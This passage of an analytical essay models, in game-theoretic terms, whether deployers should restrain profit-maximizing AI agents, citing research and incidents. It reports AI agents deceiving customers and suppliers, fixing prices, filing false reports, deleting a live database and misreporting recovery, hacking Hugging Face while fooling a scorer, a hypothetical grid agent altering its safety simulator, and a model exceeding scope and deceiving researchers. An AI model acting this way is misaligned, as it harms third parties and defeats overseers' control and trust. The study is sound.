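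The example shows that a choice between agents can create a dilemma, but not that it usually does. Madmon and Tennenholtz set the costs and bargaining shares themselves and call the example intentionally stylized. Neither party chooses between a bounded and a maximizing agent. A cheap model with a price tool isn't necessarily less restrained than an expensive one, and its deployer doesn't risk a lawsuit by using it. The payoffs include running costs but nothing like own harm, which could have turned the dilemma into another game.

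They also build a game from the measured results of bargaining experiments among 13 language models. Without intervention, the only equilibrium pairs two of Anthropic's Claude models, for a combined payoff of about 0.073. Limiting both sides to a selected group of Google's Gemini models raises the total by about 11%. They had to exclude one older Gemini model from the group because including it allowed a second equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. A restraint agreement could have the same problem if its list of permitted agents included a poor design that everyone might adopt. Recommending particular pairs of models, with small payments to those who follow the advice, raises the total by about 30%.

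The models in those experiments are now old, and the totals count only the two bargainers. But the same method would work for bounded and maximizing agents. Researchers could run every pairing of the two types in a simulated market and record what each deployer earns. The differences would give the lead gain, the catch-up gain and the business lost to a maximizing rival. Researchers would need other evidence to estimate own harm, because a simulated market has no courts or angry customers unless someone adds them.

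## What deployers gain and suffer from maximizing agents

To replace invented payoffs with real ones, a deployer could use a few measurements of what agents gain by pursuing their goals more aggressively and a few well-documented accidents, but there is very little evidence about what happens when both rivals' agents do this. Most experiments also lack a bounded agent for comparison. They show what agents do when told to win, so they provide better evidence of the harm agents cause than of how much a deployer would lose by restraining them.

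### What a bound costs in performance

Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that limiting how hard an AI system optimizes sacrifices much of its performance. If they are right, the lead gain and the catch-up gain are both large. But this is an expert judgment, not a measurement, and it concerns very capable systems. An agent that sets bicycle prices may run out of useful things to do much sooner than such systems would.

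How one measures performance also matters, because of Goodhart's law. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed how far a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure. They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' ratings kept rising, but the large model's ratings rose at first and then fell. Stopping when the large model's ratings peaked would have been the best choice by that measure, even though it would have looked like a sacrifice to anyone who saw only the smaller models' ratings.

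Suppose a pricing agent earns a shop an extra 1 million through cheaper freight and another 1 million through checkout tricks, but the tricks later cost the shop 1.5 million in refunds. A bound that stops the agent after the freight savings appears to cost the shop 1 million, but after counting the refunds, it saves the shop half a million. DeepMind's judgment is about the deployer's gain before subtracting the harm the agent does to the deployer, so it can be correct even where a bound leaves the deployer better off.

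### Agents told or trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou came closest to measuring the lead gain. They had language models write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on what the audiences preferred. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

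A bicycle shop with annual sales of 50 million that keeps 30% of each extra sale would earn just under 1 million more a year from a 6.3% increase in sales. That is far less than the lead gain of 4 million in the earlier examples, so a much smaller own harm would make the owner prefer restraint when the rival is restrained. In the experiment, buyers, voters and readers bore all the harm. Own harm was zero because the simulated customers could not return a product or sue.

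The audiences in such contests are fixed, so if both sides train equally hard, each should end up with about the share it started with. The lead gain, the catch-up gain and the rival's damage are then equal, and the payoff when both maximize is R − h. Even a small own harm makes joint restraint better for both deployers. But as own harm grows, the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony, because the two gains are equal.

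When maximizing agents compete on price, however, both deployers can gain. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, cite a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents that competed for profit settled on prices above the competitive level, which benefited both deployers at their customers' expense. If two bounded agents would have kept prices competitive, deployers do better when both agents maximize than when both are bounded (P exceeds R). The game is then a deadlock, even though customers might strongly want a restraint agreement.

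Agents can also harm suppliers and rivals, as the testing company Andon Labs found with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund but kept the money, misled suppliers about its other dealings, and drew competing agents into fixing prices.

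The extra $2,500 reflects a difference in ability between the two models, which had the same open-ended instruction, so it doesn't measure the gain from maximizing. To measure that gain, Andon Labs would have to run one model twice, once with that instruction and once with a target at which it could stop. The simulation also leaves out most of what a real owner would fear. Price fixing is a crime in many countries, and a vending company whose agent organized a cartel could owe far more than $2,500.

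*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., 2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. In each of its 40 workplace scenarios, a performance target conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. One version of each scenario orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only pressures it to. Across 12 models, the share of runs with violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and for nine of the models it was between 30% and 50%.

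The violations support the earlier worry that satisficing agents may cheat to reach a target, even though they would stop there. Since the models differed so much under the same pressure, a restraint agreement that regulates only the instructions would miss a large part of the problem. But the benchmark doesn't record what a deployer would gain from a violation, so we can't tell from it how tempting one would be.

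In Ye and Steinhardt's own experiments, agents could also punish one another by reporting violations of rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive claims. They put groups of agents into three simulated settings: marketing on social media, chatbot services that compete for users, and a fishery on a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others through instructions, the mildest of which told the agent to win at all costs but did not mention reports.

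Both kinds of bad actor broke the rules more often than the good agents did, including by inventing product claims and faking endorsements. They also filed false reports against competitors. Under a rule that removed any agent as soon as someone reported it, the specially trained bad actors got good agents removed almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings.

This matters for own harm, which includes only the losses that a deployer could have avoided by using a bounded agent. Suppose removal costs a shop 10 million, and the chance of removal is 30% with a maximizing agent and 28% with a bounded one. The shop expects to lose 3 million with the maximizing agent and 2.8 million with the bounded one, so the penalty adds only 0.2 million to own harm. Ye and Steinhardt's best alternative to the simple rule tracks how reliable each agent's reports have been and punishes repeated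 false reports more heavily. It removed good agents half as often while removing bad ones at the same rate.

In the fishery, agents that take too many fish deplete the stock for everyone, including themselves. With twenty agents on the lake, each bears only about a twentieth of the future losses that its own extra catch causes. The group can therefore lose heavily even though each agent's extra catch does little harm to that agent, which leaves a prisoner's dilemma. If the others are about to empty the lake anyway, an agent that holds back saves very little, and the game may become an assurance game.

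### When more optimization ruins the result

Gao and colleagues measured a gradual decline, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent would leave its designer much worse off than at the start. In their model, the designer's preferences about outcomes are too complicated to write down, so the agent receives a simplified version, called a proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores how things turn out and ignores what the agent did on the way. The agent knows its environment and carries out whatever plan scores highest on the proxy.

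Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by imagining two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world, so a robot it controlled would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is extremely competent and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange the world into something the designer would hate. A catastrophe is a result below a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes. Under these assumptions, catastrophes result from competence combined with the wrong goal.

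Their main theorem concerns how much the proxy must reveal about the designer's true preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold. The minimum, in bits, is

D / p

where p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome if it tries, taken for the most attainable outcome and averaged over the environments it might be in. D is a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied here to the safety threshold and to a figure slightly above the average result of pursuing an unrelated goal. Dividing by p greatly increases the requirement, because the agent may find that it can't reach the first safe outcome it knows of and will then need another, and another after that.

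Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the figure for an unrelated goal is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits (about 290 megabytes) of information about the designer's preferences. A large company might be able to supply that much. For an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes, which no company could supply. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but the conclusion that no company could meet it depends on these rough estimates.

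The theorem also depends on several assumptions. The designer must fix the objective in advance, which excludes an owner who reads the agent's logs every Friday and corrects it. The desirability of an outcome must be unrelated to what the agent can bring about. In the basic version, the agent also can't infer anything about one outcome from the designer's view of another, so a pricing agent that had learned that hidden fees are bad would not know whether fake warranties are. A second theorem relaxes this last assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalization within each group and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous under more realistic kinds of generalization, but they leave those to future work. This is a serious gap, since current language models generalize fairly well from one human preference to another.

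One example is an agent that manages software for an electricity grid and pursues a proxy based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent makes the shutdowns less sensitive, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall until there is a huge blackout. The utility could forbid this trick once someone had thought of it, but it couldn't list every such trick beforehand.

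A weaker agent can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law for an agent that trades off a higher proxy score against staying close to a harmless starting policy, much as Taylor's quantilizer stays close to its base distribution. If some harmless policies are better than others, then however little information the designer provides, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization will do better than the starting policy. Together, the two results mean that optimization can first improve the outcome and then ruin it. But the law shows only that a good level of optimization exists, not where it is or how much a deployer would gain from it.

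The argument measures loss by the designer's own preferences, which is its most useful feature for choosing an agent. If the deployer sets the goal, the catastrophe harms the deployer itself, leaving it worse off than if its agent had done nothing. The model doesn't include a rival. If a rival's agent doesn't change the loss, the deployer should refuse to use a maximizing agent, regardless of what the rival does, and the game is harmony. An assurance game could arise if the rival's agent would cause the same catastrophe first. A blackout in another city, however bad, isn't a catastrophe by this definition if the deployer doesn't care about it.

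Marklund and colleagues also note that companies usually train a system for a limited time and then freeze it, so a deployed agent doesn't explicitly optimize an objective in the way the theorem requires. Some researchers worry that frozen systems may still behave as if they were optimizing one. For now, the theorem is an argument about where deployers' own harm is heading, and it can't be used to estimate the harm from today's pricing agents.

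### Agents that damaged their deployers' own systems

Some agents have already caused costly problems for the people who used them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed the permissions an employee had set up, not the AI.

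Neither agent was trying to maximize profit, and both had fairly ordinary jobs. The problem was what they could access, so a limit on scope would have protected their deployers, but a goal with a clear end would not have. Deployers have good reason to limit scope for their own sake, and a rival's choice hardly affects that reason, because a business still wants to protect its customer records when its competitors are careless with theirs.

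In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal evaluation with fewer safeguards than the company's products have. OpenAI was both the developer and the only deployer of these agents, so some of its losses, such as delays to new models, could not happen to a bicycle shop that only deploys agents.

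OpenAI's own losses began with an outage of an internal service in early July. Later that month, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. According to OpenAI, the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. The company then spent 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by the chips that run AI models) investigating. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts value this computing time at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget, in which case the loss was research that it didn't do.

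The delays may have cost more. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that new safeguards add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. But the incident didn't cause all of these costs. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, and had separately concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the slowdown began.

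Outsiders suffered as well. The agents entered dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI found that they had breached four other services. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defenses, and for the full records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The $100 million is a demand, not an estimate of the damage, but it shows that an outsider's claim can be several times as large as the deployer's bill for investigating.

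The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Each had to solve a security puzzle and produce an answer that proved it. They soon found a way to get answers without solving the puzzles, but acted as if the automatic scorer might notice. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records and concluded that nearly all the effort went into fooling the scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so fooling it didn't improve their scores. A deployer facing no gain and millions in losses would choose restraint whatever its rivals did.

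The test also shows the risk of goals that only look bounded. An agent can stop once it solves a puzzle, but OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles before the incident, and these made up 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed with each other. Agents with very large allowances for reasoning did most of the damage. Like a pricing agent that cannot reach its profit target, they had no reason to stop, and only a cap on effort would have stopped them.

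OpenAI could have used stronger safeguards. When it later tested the agents with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that deployers can avoid much of their own harm without using a less capable agent. It also means that the finished product is much less dangerous for customers than the incident would suggest. If an accident costs 7 million and happens once in ten years, the deployer's own harm is 700,000 a year. A hundredfold reduction would bring it down to 7,000, which would tempt almost any owner to use a maximizing agent. The frequency here is invented, because one incident can't show how often accidents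 happen.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In tests, however, it went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI explained the cancellation by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

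OpenAI gave up a more capable product without any promise from its competitors to do the same. A company does this when it expects the harm to itself to exceed the gain, even if its rivals don't hold back. The decision came two months after the Hugging Face incident, when another accident would have been especially embarrassing, and while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could keep selling it. A company with nothing else to sell might have decided differently. OpenAI was also choosing which model to release, and a customer could still have given the older model an open-ended goal. So the case supports the idea that harm to the deployer itself can outweigh a gain in capability, but it doesn't show that bounded goals are in a deployer's interest.

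### How liability, insurance and limited assets move the harm

Damage to outsiders also harms the deployer when the law makes the deployer pay for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award totaled about 800 Canadian dollars, which wouldn't change many companies' choice of agent.

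The law is less settled when an agent does something nobody asked for. After the Hugging Face incident, Forlini noted that it was unclear whether the law would treat the agents as an extension of OpenAI or as something separate. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case is without merit. If courts agree with the law group, deployers would have to expect to bear a larger share of the damage their agents cause.

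Insurance, by contrast, reduces a shop's own harm, because the insurer pays claims that the shop would otherwise pay. If the premium is the same whichever agent the shop uses, it has no effect on the choice. An exclusion, a clause that removes a type of claim from the policy, leaves the shop to bear that harm itself. Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, were asking American regulators for permission to exclude claims arising from AI. Insurers can also charge less for safer agents, which is covered in the later discussion of reputation.

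An exclusion can make the shop bear the cost of harm only up to what it can pay. The legal scholar Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who can't pay for all the harm they may cause has too little reason to avoid it. A company's owners usually lose no more than they invested, so victims bear any costs the company can't pay.

Suppose a maximizing agent has a 10% chance of causing customers 50 million in harm. As before, the lead gain is 4, the catch-up gain is 6 and the rival's damage is 7. If the shop has no other own harm, everything depends on who pays the 50 million:

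| Arrangement | Shop pays after an accident | Own harm | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance, assets of at least 50 | 50 | 5 | Assurance game |
| Full liability, insurer pays 80%, flat premium | 10 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Full liability, insurance excludes AI, assets of 30 | 30 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Courts award victims half their losses, no insurance, assets of at least 50 | 25 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

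The agent is equally dangerous in every row. The exclusion would make a shop with assets of 30 million somewhat more careful, but the shop would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, and compensation for injured customers would fall 20 million short. The exclusion would produce an assurance game only for shops with assets above 40 million.

Limited assets matter more as agents become more capable. If the possible harm rises from 50 million to 5 billion, the shop with assets of 30 million still loses 30 million, and its own harm is still 3 million. All the added danger falls on other people. A large company has more to lose, but some accidents could exceed the assets of any company. Beyond that point, greater danger gives a deployer more reason for restraint only if it threatens the owners in some other way, for example because they live in the city where the electricity fails.

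### Everyday agents and highly capable ones

For everyday agents, different bounds probably put deployers in different games. Limits on what an agent can delete or spend look like a harmony game, because they have little downside and protect the deployer from losses that don't depend on its rival's choice. Limits on how hard an agent pursues profit are more likely to involve a prisoner's dilemma, because deceiving customers can win sales while the customers bear most of the harm. If agents raise prices for both shops, the game may even be a deadlock. A restraint agreement among retailers could therefore leave database permissions to each owner and concentrate on the goals they give their agents.

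The assurance game has the least direct support here. It requires either a catch-up gain that exceeds the lead gain or an accident that a rival could cause just as easily. The experiments in selling and persuasion didn't compare the two gains, and the contests for a fixed audience suggest they may be about equal. A citywide ban on automated pricing would be such an accident, but no one has measured how likely these bans are.

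With highly capable agents, the harm to a deployer itself could exceed both gains, as Marklund and colleagues' argument implies. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever a rival does, unless the rival's agent would cause the same disaster anyway. In that case, deployers face an assurance game. The game could still be a prisoner's dilemma if the damage falls mainly on outsiders, or if most of it exceeds what the deployer could ever pay. The Hugging Face incident fits none of these cases neatly, since OpenAI and several other companies suffered and the agents' extra efforts earned OpenAI nothing.

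These judgments rest on thin evidence. El and Zou used small models that are now well behind the best ones, and simulated customers may be easier or harder to deceive than real ones. None of these experiments covers all four pairings of bounded and maximizing agents. Own harm is even harder to estimate, because it is the cost of an accident multiplied by how often accidents happen. Suppose an accident would cost a shop 7 million and maximizing earns it just under 1 million a year. The owner should then restrain the agent if accidents happen more than about once in seven or eight years, at least when the rival's agent is also restrained. Existing records are far too short to show whether accidents are that frequent.

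## Doubt about rivals and disagreement about the danger

When own harm is 5 in the bicycle trade, each shop earns 10 if both use bounded agents, and neither can gain by switching. Both owners may understand this and still choose maximizing agents, which earn them 4 each. This happens if each expects the other to maximize, because a shop that stays bounded beside a maximizing rival earns only 3.

### How sure a deployer needs to be

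Let q be the probability, in an owner's opinion, that the rival's agent is bounded. Restraint then pays qR + (1 − q)S on average, and maximizing pays qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is the better choice when

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S)

The left side is the cost of wrongly maximizing beside a restrained rival, and the right side is the cost of wrongly restraining beside a maximizing one, each weighted by its probability. The two sides are equal at the critical confidence:

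q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

If the lead gain is 4 and the catch-up gain is 6, then R − T = h − 4 and P − S = 6 − h, so q* = (6 − h)/2.

| Own harm | T | R | P | S | Critical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 4.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| h = 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| h = 5.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.25 |

All three rows are assurance games, but an owner who is 60% sure of the rival would choose restraint only in the last two.

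The damage a rival does matters a great deal in a race with a single winner, although it doesn't appear in the formula for the shops. In the earlier model of two states building superintelligence, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the critical confidence is 44%. It would be 62% if a state lost 30 instead of 10 by coming second, because a state that also builds has an even chance of avoiding that loss.

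Askell and colleagues derive their five factors from the same comparison. Greater trust raises q, and each of the four changes in payoffs lowers the critical confidence, q*. Under the formula, when own harm is 5, adding 1 million to R lowers q* from a half to a third, and adding half a million to S does the same. A fund that promised half a million to any restrained shop with a maximizing rival would therefore encourage restraint as much as a bonus of 1 million to each shop for joint restraint, and it would pay out nothing as long as both shops kept the agreement.

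### When a little private doubt decides the outcome

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to choose between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if everyone does better in it, which is always true of joint restraint in an assurance game. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if, roughly, it is the safer choice for players who don't know what the others will do. For two identical shops, the risk-dominant choice is the best response to a rival who is equally likely to choose restraint or maximizing. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant when q* is below 0.5, which here means own harm above 5. When own harm is 4.5, joint restraint is better for everyone, but maximizing is the safer choice.

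If the shops differ, restraint is risk-dominant when their critical confidences add up to less than 100%. It can therefore be risk-dominant even when one owner has own harm of 4.5 and needs 75% confidence, if the other has own harm of 5.8 and needs only 10%.

Harsanyi and Selten (1988) gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed that very slight uncertainty about the payoffs can reverse this priority. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a slight error. As the errors shrink toward zero, only the risk-dominant choice remains.

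Suppose own harm is the same for both shops and could be anything from 3 to 7, and each owner estimates it separately. An owner whose estimate is below 4 will maximize whatever the rival does. An owner whose estimate is barely above 4 would choose restraint only if almost certain that the rival would too. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is roughly an even chance that it is below 4. This owner therefore maximizes too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher estimates, up to 5, where an even chance of the rival's restraint is enough for an owner to choose restraint. Owners with estimates above 6 always choose restraint, and reasoning downward from there also leads to 5.

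If own harm is really 4.7, both owners can be almost certain that they are in an assurance game, but both will still maximize and get 4.3 instead of 10. If it is 5.3, both will choose restraint.

The result holds only if extreme values are possible and each owner's error is private. If an auditor both owners trusted published one precise estimate, neither would have to guess what the other had seen, and both equilibria would be possible again. Restraint would then be possible at 4.7 but no longer certain at 5.3.

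### How fear spreads from a few deployers

Owners may also be unsure what their rival wants. One shop may have more assets to lose, better insurance, or an owner with a stronger conscience, and its rival can't see this. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied this kind of doubt between two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons.

Each country gets 0 if neither builds. A country that stays unarmed while the other builds loses d. A country that builds loses an amount that only it knows, and gains a small amount μ if the other country stays unarmed. In the terms used for the shops, μ is the lead gain, d is both the catch-up gain and the rival's damage, and the privately known loss is own harm. The argument therefore also applies to two shops that choose agents without knowing each other's own harm.

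Suppose the lead gain is 0.1, the catch-up gain and the rival's damage are 6, and own harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. Only the 2% of owners with own harm below 0.1 want to maximize whatever the rival does. The other 98% like joint restraint best. If an owner thinks the rival will maximize with probability p, maximizing pays when

h < 0.1(1 − p) + 6p

The 2% will certainly maximize. A 2% chance of facing one of them makes maximizing worthwhile for every owner whose own harm is below 0.22, which is 4.4% of owners. A 4.4% chance then raises the limit to 0.36, which brings in 7.1% of owners. After nine steps, 47% of owners maximize out of fear of the others, and after thirteen, all of them do. In the only equilibrium, both shops maximize, although there is a 96% chance that neither wanted to.

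The earlier gains of 4 and 6 can lead to the same result. If own harm is spread evenly among owners from 3.9 to 5.9, 5% of them prefer to maximize anyway, and each step adds another 5%.

Baliga and Sjöström call their requirement for this the multiplier condition. If F(h) is the share of players whose cost is at most h, the condition is that

F(h) × d ≥ h

for every possible cost. When it holds, everyone arms with certainty, however small μ is, as long as it is above zero. When it fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players hold back. It fails if few players have low costs. If only 10% of shops had own harm below 1, for example, the fear would die out before it reached the other 90%.

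They also assume that no country's cost exceeds d, so even the most peaceful country arms if it is sure that the other will. This assumption matters a lot for agents because the harm to a deployer can exceed its catch-up gain. If own harm in the first example were spread evenly from 0 to 8, a quarter of owners would keep a bounded agent whatever the rival did. Fear would then stop spreading at an own harm of 0.38, and fewer than 5% of owners would maximize.

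Baliga and Sjöström show that the fear doesn't spread if everyone knows one player's cost. In the example with own harm between 0 and 5, a shop that could prove its own harm was above about 0.22 could safely use a bounded agent, and so could any rival outside the original 2%. A single deployer might therefore reassure both sides by publishing its insurance exclusions and accident costs.

### What a promise is worth

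Publishing accounts takes more effort than making a promise. Economists call messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody "cheap talk". Such messages are hard to trust here because every owner, including one who plans to maximize, wants the rival to use a bounded agent.

Baliga and Sjöström first consider the simplest code, in which players with low costs of arming send a "hawk" message and the rest send a "dove" message. This code fails because a hawk message would provoke the other side to arm. The most dangerous players would therefore rather pass as doves, and an arms race is certain.

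Baliga and Sjöström then find a stranger code that works. Players with the lowest costs of arming and players with high costs both send the dove message, while those in between send the hawk message. If the messages differ, both players arm. If both send the hawk message, neither arms, because each has learned that the other belongs to the middle group, which prefers to match its rival. If both send the dove message, the high-cost players hold back and the lowest-cost players arm. The middle group accepts more arms races in return for knowing what the other side will do. The lowest-cost players send the same message as the peaceful ones and sometimes exploit them. Baliga and Sjöström see Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain as an example of this strategy.

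Solving their equations for the example with own harm between 0 and 5 shows that the messages could lead both shops to use bounded agents in about 55% of cases, compared with none before. One shop would exploit the other in 27% of cases, and both would maximize in 18%. If the lead gain were 0.01 instead of 0.1, both would use bounded agents in about 80% of cases, and this share approaches 100% as the lead gain approaches zero.

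Two bicycle retailers seem unlikely to settle on a code in which two threats mean peace. Baliga and Sjöström's model also has less successful equilibria, including one that produces joint restraint only about half the time when the lead gain is tiny. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie, but some owners choosing agents do have a reason to lie.

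The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more general objection in 1990. In his example, both players know that the payoffs are R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. A player who intends to play safe still gains if the other cooperates, getting 8 instead of 7. Each player will therefore promise to cooperate whatever it intends to do, so the promise carries no information. The same is true of the shops when own harm is 5, because an owner who secretly plans to maximize gets 9 if the rival believes the promise and 4 if it doesn't. In the traditional stag hunt, a hunter who plans to chase a hare gains nothing by luring the other to the stag, so his promise is easier to believe.

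Aumann's argument convinced Harsanyi, who in 1993 abandoned payoff dominance and kept only risk dominance, according to Charness's *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998). Joseph Farrell had already suggested in 1988 that whether a promise is credible might depend on when it is made. If an owner chooses the agent first and makes the promise afterwards, Aumann's criticism is compelling. An owner who promises first, and expects the rival to believe it, has a reason to keep the promise, because joint restraint yields 10 and breaking the promise yields 9. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would lead to cooperation anyway.

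Charness tested this with students in Barcelona, using three versions of Aumann's game with critical confidences between two thirds and seven eighths. In each round, one player in each pair could send the other a written message saying what they intended to do. Without messages, students cooperated 35% of the time. When senders wrote the message before choosing an action, they kept 94% of their promises to cooperate, and receivers cooperated after 94% of those promises. When senders had to choose the action first, only about half of their promises to cooperate were true. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but senders and receivers defected in 90% of their choices.

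Other experiments give Aumann more support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players send messages at once in a game with Aumann's structure. Players announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that a player who played safe had no reason to care what the other did, cooperation rose to 77%. The incentive to lie therefore seems to make promises less effective, but not useless.

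Another weakness of a promise between deployers is that a shop can change its agent's instructions so quickly that its rival can't tell whether the promise came before or after the decision. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with information about a partner's previous choice in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken. Seeing the previous choice worked better where players had good reason to distrust messages. Deployers would likewise have more reason to trust last month's agent logs than a new promise.

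### Why large groups find it harder

With more than two deployers, each may need to be confident about all the others. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested an extreme case in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the experiment in detail. Students chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 while another student chose 1 earned 10 cents.

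Students in groups of 14 to 16 began with widely scattered effort choices, which fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing the lowest effort. Misunderstanding the game doesn't explain the drop, because when the experimenters made effort free, 96% chose the highest effort by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% chose the lowest effort within five rounds.

Pairs did much better than the large groups under the same payoffs. With a fixed partner, 90% of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. With a new partner each round, choices showed no clear trend. Students therefore seem to have moved toward the highest effort because they met the same person again, but even when partners changed, pairs avoided the collapse that occurred in the large groups.

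If the only choices were 7 and 1, a student would need to be at least 50% sure that everyone else would choose 7. With one partner, that means 50% confidence in that person. With fifteen others who choose independently, it means about 95.5% confidence in each of them.

The shops face a similar problem if misbehavior by any one of them would bring a citywide ban on automated pricing. With the earlier figures, a shop that maximizes loses 1 if every other shop is restrained and gains 3 if the ban is coming anyway. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the owner is at least 75% sure that nobody else will trigger the ban. With sixteen shops, this requires about 98% confidence in each of the other fifteen. Lost customers are less of a problem, because one maximizing shop can take only a limited number from each of the others. A restraint agreement with many members would therefore be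 most fragile where a single agent can cause serious harm to all of them.

### When deployers disagree about the danger

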